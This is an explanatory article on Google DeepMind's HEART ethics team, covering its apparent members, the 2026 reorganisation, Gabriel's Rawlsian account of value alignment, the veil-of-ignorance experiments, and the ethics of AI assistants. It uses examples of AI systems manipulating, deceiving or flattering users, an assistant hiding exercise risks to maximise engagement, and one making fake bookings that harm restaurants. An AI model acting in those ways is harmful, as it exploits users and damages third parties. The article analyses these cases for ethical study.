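# The researchers of Google DeepMind's Humanity, Ethics and Alignment Research Team (HEART) and their work

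## The team, its people and their backgrounds

The Humanity, Ethics and Alignment Research Team (HEART) is a group of philosophers, social scientists and computer scientists at Google DeepMind, the laboratory where Google develops its most advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The political philosopher Iason Gabriel leads the team. It works on the moral and social questions that AI raises, such as whose values an AI system should follow when people disagree, and how coming to treat a chatbot as a friend affects a person.

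HEART seems to have no public list of members. Some of the researchers who write with Gabriel work elsewhere in Google, and others hold or have held university posts. There is firm public evidence that two of the seven people below are members. For the other five, the evidence is indirect or missing.

### Purpose and place in the company

The fullest public description of HEART is in Google DeepMind's job advertisement *Research Scientist, Humanity, Ethics and Alignment*, which had a closing date of 8 November 2024. The company wrote that the team takes on "research questions at the ethical frontier of AI technology". It wanted HEART to anticipate the wider consequences of advanced AI, align the technology with human values, and guide its design and release. The team was then working with DeepMind's foundational research, safety and policy groups on AI agents, advanced assistants and value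 alignment.

The team's members came from philosophy, political science, computer science, and science and technology studies, which examines how technology and society shape each other. Applicants needed a doctorate in philosophy, social science, computer science or a related subject, influential publications on AI and society, and some technical knowledge. Experience of bringing in the views of different communities was an advantage.

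The new scientist would publish research and contribute to DeepMind's own planning, development and evaluation of AI systems. Internal advice of this kind leaves little public trace, so people outside the company can't easily tell how often it has changed a product.

DeepMind placed HEART inside a larger unit called "GDM responsibility research (R2)", where GDM stands for Google DeepMind. The company also has an ethics team named Responsible Development & Innovation (ReDI), for which it advertised a post in another recruitment notice, *AI Ethics and Safety Policy Researcher*. That person would study new risks, such as those from AI that persuades people or adapts itself to them, and then write guidelines and policies to keep DeepMind's products in line with Google's AI Principles. The two teams cover many of the same subjects, but writing rules is central to the ReDI post and is not among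 the HEART post's listed duties.

### Basic terms

**Value alignment** means making an AI system act in line with appropriate human values or principles. This takes more than obedience, because a system that does exactly what its user asks may still harm someone else. Someone also has to decide which values are appropriate.

An **AI assistant** is an AI system that takes requests in ordinary typed or spoken sentences, then plans and carries out actions for the user. Asked to arrange a trip to Leeds, an assistant would compare trains, buy the ticket and add the journey to the user's calendar. A chatbot that only describes the available trains does not meet this definition, because it does not act.

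An **AI agent** is an AI system that pursues goals over several steps with limited human direction. The term is broader than "assistant" because an agent doesn't have to talk with anyone or serve a particular user. For example, a program that monitors a company's computers and repairs faults on its own is an agent.

**Artificial general intelligence (AGI)** is AI that matches people across a broad range of cognitive tasks. Researchers use "post-AGI" to describe the society that would follow such systems.

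**Sociotechnical** research studies an AI system together with the people and institutions that use it or are affected by it. A purely technical test of a medical chatbot would measure how often its answers are correct, while a sociotechnical study would also examine which patients rely on it and what their doctors do when they disagree with its answers.

### The people

Gabriel's position is the best documented. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Oxford Philosophy, Law, and Politics Colloquium*, a programme of talks for 2026–27, introduces him as a Senior Staff Research Scientist at Google DeepMind and the leader of HEART. He has a doctorate in political philosophy from Oxford, where he also taught moral and political philosophy. MINT, a research group on the philosophy of AI with which he is affiliated, says in its profile *Iason Gabriel* that he also worked for the United Nations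 Development Programme in Lebanon and Sudan and held visiting positions at Harvard, Princeton, Berkeley and the World Bank. He still works on distributive justice and human rights, as well as value alignment. *Time* magazine named him one of the 100 most influential people in AI in 2024.

The date of Gabriel's arrival is less certain. me.sh's *Iason Gabriel*, a machine-compiled profile, gives it as August 2017. MINT's text, which predates the Oxford programme, lists him in DeepMind's "Ethics Research Team", which may be an earlier name for HEART or a different group.

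Matija Franklin is the other person for whom there is direct evidence of membership. In *Matija Franklin*, his mentor profile for MATS, an AI safety research training programme, he writes that he is a research scientist in HEART. He describes his work as anticipating the effects of advanced AI on society and guiding the design and deployment of AI agents, wording close to that of the 2024 recruitment notice. The two-sentence profile does not cover his training or earlier posts.

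Geoff Keeling has worked with Gabriel on some of the research most closely associated with the team, but his website gives his employer simply as Google, where he is a Staff Research Scientist. The 2024 report on the ethics of AI assistants, which he led with Gabriel and Arianna Manzini, lists him under Google Research, a separate division from DeepMind. He took his doctorate in philosophy at Bristol, where he worked with Richard Pettigrew and Brad Hooker, and then held a postdoctoral post at Stanford under the political theorist Rob Reich. He is also a fellow of the Institute of Philosophy in London and an associate fellow of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. Keeling and Winnie Street wrote a forthcoming book on AI welfare as fellows of the London institute, not on behalf of Google or HEART.

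What is known about Manzini comes from her publications, and there is no direct public evidence of her training or of which team she belongs to. The bibliographic database entry *Arianna Manzini* lists at least 14 papers between 2022 and 2025. The early ones cover soft robots made from recycled materials, the safety of robotic swarms, and what it means for a person to trust an autonomous machine. In 2024 she turned to AI assistants but kept writing about trust, with one paper that year on whether users should trust them. She has written repeatedly with Gabriel and Keeling, including a piece in *Nature* on the ethics of AI agents.

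Atoosa Kasirzadeh came to AI ethics from engineering and mathematics. *Atoosa Kasirzadeh*, a biography from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, lists two degrees in systems engineering and two doctorates, one in mathematics from the École Polytechnique de Montréal and one in the philosophy of science and technology from Toronto. She went on to lead research at the University of Edinburgh's Centre for Technomoral Futures and a research group at the Alan Turing Institute, and was a visiting researcher at Google Research. The biography describes her as an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University, in both the philosophy department and the department of software and societal systems. The academic directory PhilPeople lists her as both a professor there and a research scientist at Google DeepMind. In 2026 she moved from part-time to full-time work at DeepMind.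 Her post there is well supported, but her place in HEART is not, because none of these descriptions mentions a team.

Laura Weidinger has worked at DeepMind, but it is unclear whether she still does. Some years ago, the Gradient Podcast introduced her as a senior research scientist there who was also studying for a doctorate at Cambridge on ways of measuring the ethics of AI systems. Before that, she had taken a master's degree in neuroscience, philosophy and cognitive science at the Humboldt University of Berlin, worked on technology policy for the British trade association techUK, and studied human learning at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. Her page *Selected Research* lists contributions to several DeepMind systems, including the language models Gopher and Gemini. But on her current homepage, she calls herself a "Responsible AI Researcher & Speaker" and names no employer.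 She specialises in the sociotechnical evaluation of AI risks, which is close to HEART's interests but does not establish that she is a member of the team.

The case for placing Adam Bales in HEART is the weakest, because no direct public evidence puts him on the team. He took a master's degree at Monash University in Australia and a doctorate at Cambridge, then held a research fellowship at St John's College, Cambridge, from 2017 to 2021, according to the University of Oxford's *Adam Bales*. Reuben College's *Adam Bales*, an Oxford page that was online in April 2025, lists his later posts as assistant director for philosophy at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, a research centre, and research fellow at the college. His interests range from decision theory, the study of rational choice, to the ethical and social questions of AI. Neither page connects him with DeepMind.

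| Person | Latest documented post | Main subject | Evidence of membership in HEART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iason Gabriel | Senior Staff Research Scientist, Google DeepMind | Value alignment, justice, human rights | Direct: Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI names him as leader |
| Matija Franklin | Research Scientist, Google DeepMind | Societal effects of AI agents | Direct: his own statement to MATS |
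| Geoff Keeling | Staff Research Scientist, Google | Manipulation, trust, digital minds | Indirect: joint work with Gabriel |
| Arianna Manzini | Not confirmed | Trust in robots and AI assistants | Indirect: joint work with Gabriel |
| Atoosa Kasirzadeh | Research Scientist, Google DeepMind | Ethics and governance of AI | DeepMind post only; team unknown |
| Laura Weidinger | Independent profile; earlier at DeepMind | Sociotechnical evaluation of AI risks | Past DeepMind post only; team unknown |
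| Adam Bales | University of Oxford (April 2025) | Ethics of AI, decision theory | None |

### Hiring and reorganisation in 2026

DeepMind hired more people to study AI's effects on society during 2026, but it is unclear whether any of them joined HEART. One was the philosopher Henry Shevlin, hired in May, who has kept a post at the Leverhulme Centre in Cambridge. His CV lists his subjects as machine minds, human–AI relationships and "AGI & human flourishing", which is also the name of a DeepMind programme he contributes to. These subjects are close to HEART's work, but he does not mention the team, and there is no other evidence that he belongs to it.

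A month later, on 18 June, Google DeepMind advertised a job in London for a researcher to study what AGI would do to political institutions, the economy, law and personal relationships (*Research Scientist, Social Sciences, Post-AGI Research*, 2026). Applicants could come from economics, sociology, law or psychology as well as philosophy and computer science, and needed two years of experience in AI research. The duties included running experiments and building tools to measure AGI's effects on society, so the job was more empirical than the 2024 HEART vacancy. The notice does not mention HEART.

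DeepMind's leaders also write publicly about such questions. The DeepMind Institute, an essay platform started by researchers from Google and Google DeepMind, opened in September 2026. Its first essays cover economic policy for AGI, monitoring AI systems' written reasoning, and utopian thought after the twentieth century. Contributors include DeepMind co-founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, but none of the seven people profiled above. The institute describes the essays as conversation starters that do not represent Google's official view.

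On 5 August Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and Hassabis announced new leadership arrangements for the laboratory in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (2026). Later that month the press reported that Google would move a responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind to its global affairs organisation. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dated the wider reorganisation to early September and noted that the move would bring the team closer to Google's lobbying and public policy work.

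Some staff objected because they feared the team would lose independence and become worse at spotting risks and cybersecurity threats in new models, DIGITIMES reported. *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, by the whistleblower support group Blueprint for Free Speech, adds a concern about access. Access matters because people who look for dangers in a model need to see it early and talk to the engineers building it. The team could lose independence because a global affairs department presents the company to governments and has little to gain from an alarming finding by its own staff.

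Conversely, a team outside DeepMind could be freer to criticise because it no longer answers to the people who want to release the model, though this argument would be stronger if the team were moving to an audit department.

In April 2024, Google announced in *Building for our AI future* that it was moving its research division's Responsible AI teams into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". The people leaving in 2026 may not be the ones who moved in 2024, but if being near the engineers helped the earlier group, the later transfer gives up some of that benefit.

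It is not publicly known whether HEART was part of the transfer. This is plausible because HEART was in the responsibility research unit in 2024. But that was nearly two years before the transfer, and the press described the departing team by its work on threats in new models, which sounds more like testing and policy than philosophy. The Oxford programme places Gabriel and HEART at DeepMind, but it does not settle the question because it was already online in July, before the reorganisation.

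## Whose values AI should follow

Gabriel argues that AI systems should act on principles that people with different values could accept as fair, rather than on the values of any single person or moral theory. He set out this position in 2020 and has since developed it with Keeling, Weidinger, Kasirzadeh and others. The difficult part is choosing these principles fairly, and most published objections concern that.

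### The technical and the normative problem

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) divides value alignment into two problems. The technical problem is how to build a system that reliably acts on the values its designers give it. The normative problem is which values those should be.

Gabriel doubts the "simple thesis", the view that engineers can build a system able to take any set of values and philosophers can choose the values later. His main example is reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. This resembles utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall. A system trained this way is well suited to maximising a total but may be bad at respecting rights, because a right protects a person even when breaking it would benefit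 many others. The engineers' choice of method may therefore limit which values they can build in.

That example is dated, because developers now train language models on written principles, which can include principles about rights. Gabriel also argues that engineers can't avoid choosing values by letting a system learn them from human behaviour, and this argument has lasted better. Someone still has to decide whose behaviour the system learns from and whether to leave out people who are plainly cruel. Most people's conduct could also be wrong, so data about it can't settle how AI ought to behave.

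### Six things an AI system could follow

Gabriel compares six possible targets for alignment. Suppose that someone asks an AI assistant to book a table for dinner on Saturday.

An assistant that follows *instructions* literally could choose any table, even one 200 miles away. Gabriel's own example is King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that. An assistant that follows the user's *intentions* would look nearby and keep to a sensible price. But people sometimes intend foolish or harmful things.

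The assistant could instead follow *revealed preferences*, which are those a person's behaviour shows. If the user gets drunk in the same bar every Saturday, it would book a table there. Gabriel thinks behaviour is a poor guide because people act out of addiction or ignorance, and those who have always had little may learn not to want more. The assistant could also follow *informed preferences*, which are what the user would want if they were rational and knew the facts, such as the restaurant's failed hygiene inspection. This would avoid the user's mistakes, but a well-informed user could still want to hurt someone.

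An assistant could also serve the user's *interests*, meaning what is objectively good for them. This target is less controversial than it sounds, because people agree fairly widely that health, security and friendship make a life go better. However, serving the user's interests does not settle what to do when they conflict with someone else's. For example, a diner may benefit from leaving a restaurant without paying but has no right to do so.

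Gabriel therefore prefers to align AI with *values*, so that the system does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines it. Moral principles can take the other targets into account. For example, a principle might require the system to follow the user's intentions unless this would harm someone else. Principles can also cover animals and people not yet born, who give no instructions.

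### Fair principles for people who disagree

Gabriel takes his method for choosing principles from John Rawls, the American political philosopher who wrote *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls asked how people who disagree about religion and morality could agree on the basic rules of a society. He thought free and reasonable people would keep disagreeing about fundamental values however long they argued, which he called reasonable pluralism.

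Even if someone discovered the true moral theory, reasonable pluralism means they could not persuade everyone else to accept it. Building the theory into powerful AI would therefore impose it on people who reject it. For this reason, Gabriel calls alignment a political problem. He considers three ways to find principles without imposing them like this.

One approach is to look for an overlapping consensus, Rawls's term for agreement on shared rules among people who hold different fundamental views. Human rights are the best candidate. One person may support them because they believe human life is sacred, and another because human rights reduce suffering. But people agree more readily on rights against violence than on rights to goods such as healthcare. Human rights also mainly govern how states treat individuals, so they leave open much of what an AI system should do.

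Gabriel is also wary of the consensus in published codes of AI ethics. Jobin and colleagues reviewed 84 such documents and found agreement on a few principles, such as transparency and fairness, but not on what these meant. Companies had written the largest share, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented.

Another way is Rawls's veil of ignorance, which means choosing principles without knowing one's position in society. Someone who might turn out to be poor has a reason to avoid rules that sacrifice the poor. Rawls predicted that people behind the veil would give priority to the worst-off, while the economist John Harsanyi thought they would choose whatever produced the greatest overall benefit. Gabriel suggests that they would want AI to be safe and open to human control, and might oppose large gaps between those who gain from it and those who lose. A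 strong version of that opposition would require AI to benefit the world's poorest people before it counted as aligned.

The remaining option is to combine people's actual views, by calculation or by voting. Calculation is difficult because Kenneth Arrow and other social choice theorists proved that no rule for combining individual rankings into a group ranking can meet a few mild-looking conditions at once. Voting has similar problems, but it can give principles legitimacy because people have actually endorsed them, whereas the veil of ignorance shows only what people would agree to.

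Gabriel's 2022 essay *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* applies Rawls's theory of justice to AI. Rawls meant his principles for the "basic structure" of society, the main institutions that shape people's chances in life. Gabriel argues that when AI becomes part of those institutions, it has to meet a standard of public justification, support citizens' rights and produce fair outcomes, especially for the worst-off.

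A system that decides welfare claims clearly falls under these demands, but a company's chatbot is a harder case. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*, a Rawlsian study of AI ethics, describes a dispute among scholars about what belongs to the basic structure. Some include only institutions with the legal power to coerce people, which would leave out private companies. If the test is depth of influence, a chatbot with a billion users might well belong to it.

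### When an assistant serves its user at others' expense

Gabriel's comparison of the six targets mostly concerns one person and one AI system. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), the report he led with Manzini and Keeling, considers four parties: the AI system, the user, the developer and society. An assistant is misaligned when it unduly favours one of them at another's expense. For example, an assistant favours its developer over its users if it is designed to keep lonely people talking because long conversations earn the developer money.

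The dinner booking shows how an assistant can favour its user too much. Suppose the user has not decided where to eat, so the assistant books tables at six restaurants and cancels five of the bookings an hour before dinner. The user is delighted, but five restaurants have lost income, and other people have stayed at home because the restaurants looked full. If millions of people used the same assistant, restaurants would start demanding deposits from every diner.

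This assistant is misaligned on the four-party account, although it would be perfectly aligned if alignment concerned only the user. The obvious remedy is a rule such as "hold one booking at a time", but the parties may want different rules. Restaurants might want a day's notice of any cancellation, while a developer whose assistant competes with others might want no rule.

According to the 2024 report, the principles should probably come from a fair process of social deliberation and have people's active endorsement. They may also vary with local customs. The report puts governments "in pole position" to make laws for AI.

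### Alignment as the fair treatment of claims

Gabriel (2025), in *A Matter of Principle*, written with Keeling, turns this answer into a general theory. They reject two popular accounts of alignment. One is that AI should follow human intentions, and the other is that it should be "helpful, honest and harmless", a formula that some developers use. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An account of alignment must guide AI systems that work in many settings and affect many people.
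2. Neither human intentions nor the "helpful, honest and harmless" formula gives enough guidance for this.
3. AI systems also need a justification that their operators can offer to the people they affect.
4. These people have different beliefs about value, so a justification that depends on one group's beliefs will fail for the others.
5. Principles that result from a fair process can meet this standard of public justification.
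6. AI systems should therefore be aligned with the principles that fair processes produce.

The argument works well against the view that following the user's intentions is enough. The assistant that booked six tables did what its user intended, but the restaurant owners can still reasonably ask why that should satisfy them. The claim that a fair process can justify its results to everyone is harder to defend. People often accept that an election was fair and still think the winning policy is unjust. Gabriel and Keeling's argument requires people to accept a principle because of how it was chosen, which is hard for those who think the principle is seriously wrong.

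*The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that builds on Gabriel's 2020 paper, considers how much each person's claim should count. It uses the philosopher John Broome's theory that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength, and defends adding randomness to automated decisions. If an algorithm always favours the strongest claim, people with slightly weaker claims may get nothing every time, whereas a weighted lottery would give them a chance. Gabriel could accept this as one of the principles that a fair process might choose. But someone would have to judge the strength of each claim, and people with different values will judge it differently.

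In a later commentary, *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin discuss resource-rational contractualism, an approach in which an AI system estimates what the affected people would agree to and takes shortcuts when full reasoning would require too many resources. They suggest a modified version, centred on impartial deliberation, that could both identify principles and guide an AI system's own moral reasoning. An imagined agreement takes far fewer resources to reach than a real one, but it lacks the actual endorsement that gives voting its legitimacy.

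### The veil-of-ignorance experiments

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023), Weidinger, McKee, Gabriel and colleagues tested whether the veil changes the principles people choose for AI. They recruited 2,508 people in the UK across five online studies and analysed the answers of 2,101, after excluding those who had misunderstood the task.

Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for a small bonus. Participants in most of the studies believed the other three members were people, though they were really computer programs. The researchers assigned the four fields at random, and some fields had many more trees than others. An AI assistant would help with the harvest, and the participant chose its principle:

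- Under the *maximising* principle, the assistant collected as many trees as possible, which meant helping players in the richest fields.
- Under the *prioritarian* principle, it collected trees for the players who were most disadvantaged at the start.

The control group knew their own fields when they chose. The veil group found out only afterwards.

The table gives the results as odds ratios. The odds of a choice are the share of people who make it divided by the share who don't. A ratio above 1 means the odds were higher in the veil group. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

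| Study | Set-up | Recruited (analysed) | Choosing the prioritarian principle | Keeping the first choice against self-interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Described game | 239 (209) | 9.3 (2.7–37.6) | 8.6 (2.3–34.0) |
| 2 | Larger repeat of study 1 | 890 (776) | 2.6 (1.5–4.5) | 3.8 (1.9–7.7) |
| 3 | Live game with an avatar | 891 (707) | 2.2 (1.2–4.0) | 3.3 (1.1–10.5) |
| 4 | Participants knew the others were bots | 253 (213) | 4.5 (1.4–16.8) | No significant difference |
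| 5 | Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | 235 (196) | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Studies 2 and 3 give the best estimate of the size of the effect because they were the largest and the researchers registered their plans in advance. If half of a control group chose the prioritarian principle, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that about 72% of the veil group did.

The last column concerns a second choice, made after the harvest, when the researchers gave each participant a new field and asked which principle they would choose for another round. Some people now stood to lose by repeating their first choice. Among those in study 2 who had first chosen the prioritarian principle, 66% of the veil group kept it, against 30% of the control group. The groups differed little among those who had first chosen the maximising principle, which 29% of the veil group and 33%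 of the control group kept.

These figures fit Rawls's prediction that people would still endorse their choice once the veil was lifted. But the extra round was hypothetical, so nobody gave up real money to stand by a principle. In study 3 the researchers also had to exclude 421 people from this test because their harvests did not match the advantage or disadvantage of their fields.

Weidinger and colleagues think the veil works mainly by making people consider fairness. In study 1, mentions of fairness accounted for 51% of the variation in the veil group's choices, by one statistical measure. Attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5%, and political views for less than 3%. The 51% figure probably overstates the influence of fairness, because participants explained their choice after making it, and someone who has just helped the worst-off will naturally call that fair.

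The smaller studies complicate this explanation. People in study 4 still favoured the worst-off when they knew the other players were bots, who could not be treated unfairly in any ordinary sense. In study 5, the effect was no longer detectable without the verbal descriptions, so words such as "most disadvantaged" may have partly caused it.

The experiments also hid less than Rawls's veil, which hides people's moral beliefs as well as their social position. Participants didn't know which field they would get, but nothing else was hidden from them. The results show that people choose more impartially when they can't tell what they stand to gain, but they don't show that the veil can settle a dispute between, say, a religious conservative and a secular liberal. Participants' political views made little difference, which is encouraging, but harvesting trees raises few of the questions on which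 such people disagree.

Participants also had only two principles to choose from. Earlier experiments had found support for mixed principles, such as guaranteeing everyone a minimum and maximising overall gains above it. The researchers recommend testing mixed principles for AI and studying people from other cultures.

### Different norms for different conversations

The harvesting game had a single task with a clear aim, but people may ask a chatbot for a proof, a political argument or a ghost story. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue in *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that the norms for good speech differ between such settings. They wanted to do more than remove insults and falsehoods, because a chatbot with no obvious faults may still be poor at conversation.

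They begin with four maxims from the philosopher Paul Grice. Speakers should give as much information as the conversation needs, say only what they have good reason to think true, keep to the point and be clear. These maxims apply very widely, but what they require depends on the purpose of the conversation. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare three settings:

- Scientific discussion aims at knowledge, so accuracy and evidence matter most, although a school textbook may simplify more than a journal article.
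- Democratic debate helps people who disagree to live and work together, so it needs civility. Chatbots are not citizens and have no right to free speech, so holding them to this standard does them no wrong.
- Creative writing aims at originality, so a chatbot may say false things and, in private, rude ones.

The sentence "The minister is a thief" would therefore need strong evidence in a research paper and might be uncivil in a public debate, but could be a good opening for a crime novel.

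The standard for judging an utterance also depends on its kind. Factual claims can be judged by whether they are true, and advice by whether it serves an end that the listener has reason to pursue. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think that chatbots should mostly avoid promises they cannot keep, expressions of feelings they may not have, and declarations that require authority, such as declaring war. But they allow that a therapy chatbot might say "I'm sorry to hear that" if this helps the patient and the patient knows that they are talking to a chatbot. Their worry about promises applies less to newer agents that can remember a commitment and act on it.

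Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that real conversations often mix settings. Political satire, for example, is both creative and democratic, and a general-purpose chatbot has to work out which norms apply during the conversation. A wider objection is that principles need interpretation even when people choose them fairly.

*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) cites evidence that principles often conflict or give no answer when people compare AI responses for training. The model's interpretation then shapes its behavior, and some of its choices become visible only when people use it. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) finds that principles leave a similar gap for the human annotators who make those comparisons. Annotators weigh competing principles much as judges do, but with far less scrutiny. The danger is "alignment-washing", where a respectable list of principles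 gives false assurance about how a system behaves.

Gabriel and Keeling can reply that their fair processes would produce principles sensitive to context. This helps, but even detailed principles need interpretation in unforeseen cases. A fair process would also need to examine how annotators and models apply the principles.

### Who runs the fair process?

Someone has to organise a fair process, choose who takes part and decide when it ends. An AI company in that role would have a commercial interest in the result. By Gabriel's standards, a company cannot replace public deliberation. In 2020 Gabriel treated the large number of corporate ethics codes as a problem for any claim of consensus, and wrote that AI making decisions on a national or international scale may need democratic endorsement. A company could pay for a citizens' assembly and publish its conclusions, but it would lack the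 authority to make them binding on everyone else.

The team has said much more about what a fair process should achieve than about how to run one. The researchers behind the veil-of-ignorance experiments told PsyPost (2023) that how to run fair and inclusive processes was "still left open". One alternative is to leave the decision to moral experts, which *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Baum and Steingrüber, 2025) compares with democratic approaches. Gabriel would object on the grounds of reasonable pluralism that even if the experts were right, they could not convince everyone who had to live with their decision.

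Gabriel's employment by an AI developer raises a related concern. *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, an essay on industry ties in philosophy, warns that philosophers with such ties may neglect important questions even when their arguments are sound. A developer's employees might, for example, neglect the question of whether to build a system at all. Gabriel did raise it in 2020, writing that the development of particular forms of AI is not inevitable, but only in a few sentences at the end of a long paper.

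Schuster and Kilov (2025) take a different approach in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, focusing less on who chooses the principles and more on who is accountable for the results. Schuster is a research fellow at MINT and Kilov is a research affiliate there. They examine three ways of putting values into AI: collecting moral judgments from the public, training models on people's ratings of their answers, and training them on a written constitution. They conclude that none of these sufficiently justifies or legitimizes a model's answers when reasonable people disagree.

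Schuster and Kilov take unelected officials as their model. People usually accept public health officials' decisions because elected institutions oversee those officials, and because the officials can give reasons that others can challenge. Gabriel could agree with much of this, since he also wants AI systems to be justifiable to those they affect. But this kind of accountability has the practical advantage of not requiring society to agree on principles first. A restaurant that loses money because an AI assistant made fake bookings needs somewhere to complain, whether or not anyone consulted it beforehand.

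*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) gives another reason why a fair choice of principles is not enough. LaCroix compares alignment to an employer delegating work to an employee. Alignment can fail because people want different things, because the system's formal objective misses what they want, or because they cannot see what the system is doing. A fair process deals mainly with the disagreement among people. A city could hold an excellent public debate about predictive policing and still end up with a biased system, because arrest records are a poor measure of crime.

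Gabriel has a good reply to part of this, since he argued from the start that the normative and technical problems are connected. LaCroix also thinks that alignment needs permanent institutions through which people can contest and change decisions. Gabriel expresses a related concern in his 2020 paper, where he warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality because earlier generations accepted many injustices. But he also wants the principles to be stable, and he has not said how often people should be able to reconsider them.

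## Relationships with AI assistants and the moral status of AI

An AI assistant that treats everyone's claims fairly could still harm its user, for example by being so persuasive or likeable that the user stops thinking independently. Gabriel, Manzini, Keeling and their colleagues have written about this danger since 2024. They argue that assistants should serve people's long-term interests and leave them in control of their choices, and that developers have special duties when people depend on their products. Some of these researchers now also ask whether an AI system could have interests that matter for its own sake.

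### The 2024 report

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, which introduced the four-party account of alignment, has 57 authors and 20 chapters. It covers the technology first, then alignment, safety and misuse, then the relationship between assistant and user, and finally effects on society such as misinformation and economic change.

The report defines an assistant by its function, which is to plan and carry out actions for a user in line with the user's expectations. Under this definition, a system that books the wrong flight is a faulty assistant, whereas a definition based on ability would exclude it. The definition contains no moral conditions, so an assistant that harms its user still counts as one. Acting in line with the user's expectations means avoiding methods that would surprise the user, even if the instructions allow them.

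Gabriel and his co-authors call their method "sociotechnical speculative ethics". They reason about systems that do not yet exist, using evidence about older technologies and the people who use them. They argue that anyone who waits for certainty about a technology's effects will probably be too late to change them. They acknowledge that a group mostly of experts will have blind spots, and recommend experiments and public participation to correct them. Much of their evidence on attachment comes from voice assistants, social robots and companion apps such as Replika, so their forecasts need checking against newer systems.

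### How an assistant can influence its user

The report's chapter on influence, led by Seliem El-Sayed, describes five ways to change what a person thinks or does:

- *Rational persuasion* gives reasons. A fitness assistant might explain that exercise is good for the heart.
- *Manipulation* bypasses a person's reasoning. The same assistant might play on the user's worries about their body.
- *Deception* causes a false belief, such as that a strenuous exercise carries no risk of injury.
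- *Coercion* leaves no acceptable alternative, as blackmail does.
- *Exploitation* takes unfair advantage of someone's circumstances. An online casino might use AI to spot gambling addicts and offer them free bets just as they are about to leave.

Exploitation does not always leave the victim worse off. Someone who sells water at a huge price to a person dying of thirst exploits that person but also saves their life.

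Rational persuasion is usually acceptable because it respects people's ability to decide for themselves. But good reasons can still lead someone into harm, and some choices, such as becoming a parent, change a person's values. One philosopher the report cites thinks people have a right to discover for themselves who they will become by making such a choice. That right would limit how hard an assistant should argue for either side.

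An AI assistant can manipulate people even if nobody intends it to. For example, a fitness assistant trained to maximise the time people spend with it may hide the dangers of exercising too much. The chapter therefore focuses on the mechanisms through which assistants influence people, and proposes safeguards for each.

| Source of influence | Proposed safeguards |
|---|---|
| The assistant seems familiar and trustworthy | Less use of phrases such as "I feel"; limits on memory and personalisation; reminders that it is not a person |
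| It seems to know everything | Labels on material from web searches; easy ways to check claims |
| The user is vulnerable | Age checks; a default safe mode; prompts to take a break; referral to crisis services |
| It gives false information | Answers that cite sources; watermarks on AI-generated content |
| It hides its aims | Notices that it is trying to influence the user, and how |
| It applies emotional pressure | Restrictions on flattery, bullying and gaslighting |

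El-Sayed and colleagues extended this analysis to generative AI more widely in a separate paper on persuasion. Their approach lets a developer weaken a mechanism before knowing exactly what harm it will cause. A drawback is that some of the same features make assistants useful. For example, an assistant with no memory will not seem like an old friend, but its users will have to repeat their allergies each time they order dinner.

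Most of these safeguards concern an assistant's manner or honesty, and later evidence suggests that agreement may matter more than manner. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers prompted AI systems to adopt particular personalities and opinions. Sharing a user's opinions had substantially stronger effects than matching their personality. An assistant with a flat, mechanical tone could therefore still win people over by agreeing with them. The 2024 report does warn that this habit, known as sycophancy, could narrow people's beliefs and make them less interested in understanding anyone else's.

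### Attachment to something that seems human

Anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits to non-human things, is largely involuntary. A name, a realistic voice or a "typing" icon can trigger it, even in people who know they are talking to a machine. Developers choose some of these cues, but others come from the human writing used to train the models, so removing an avatar will not stop a model from talking like a person. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* cites research that found that about a fifth of the dialogues in common training sources contain statements that would be anthropomorphic if an AI system made them, such as a claim to have cried at a film.

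The report attributes most near-term harm to trust and emotional attachment. Warm replies can lead a user to confide increasingly intimate things, which gives the company sensitive data. The user may also become more willing to accept the assistant's views or to rely on it in a crisis that needs a professional. Some users come to feel responsible for a companion's supposed needs and give up time and money to meet them.

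Interviews and accounts from people with AI partners fit the 2024 report's forecast about privacy. In *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026), participants felt safe sharing personal information because their AI partners seemed caring, attentive and non-judgmental. Some also asked their AI partner what they should disclose. This is worse than the report predicted, because the system that collects personal information also advises users on whether to disclose it.

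The report recommends that AI systems always disclose that they are AI, and that developers weigh the benefits of each human-like feature against its risks before adding it. It also suggests long-term studies of users and small obstacles to over-reliance, such as a delay before advice appears. Disclosure is the most widely accepted of these measures, but it can't be enough because people form attachments to systems they know are artificial.

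### What makes a relationship appropriate

Manzini, Gabriel, Keeling and three colleagues wrote the report's chapter on relationships and developed the subject in a 2024 conference paper, *The Code That Binds Us*. They use four values from human relationships to identify bad relationships with AI. They do not describe an ideal relationship, because people can reasonably disagree about what that would be.

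*Benefit* requires that a relationship not consistently do more harm than good. In an extreme case of bad advice, a New Zealand supermarket's AI meal planner gave customers a recipe in 2023 that would have produced chlorine gas.

*Flourishing* is about personal growth. One Replika user liked having a companion without the "baggage, attitude, ego" of other people. The chapter raises the concern that constant agreement gives people no reason to question themselves and may lead them to expect the same from friends.

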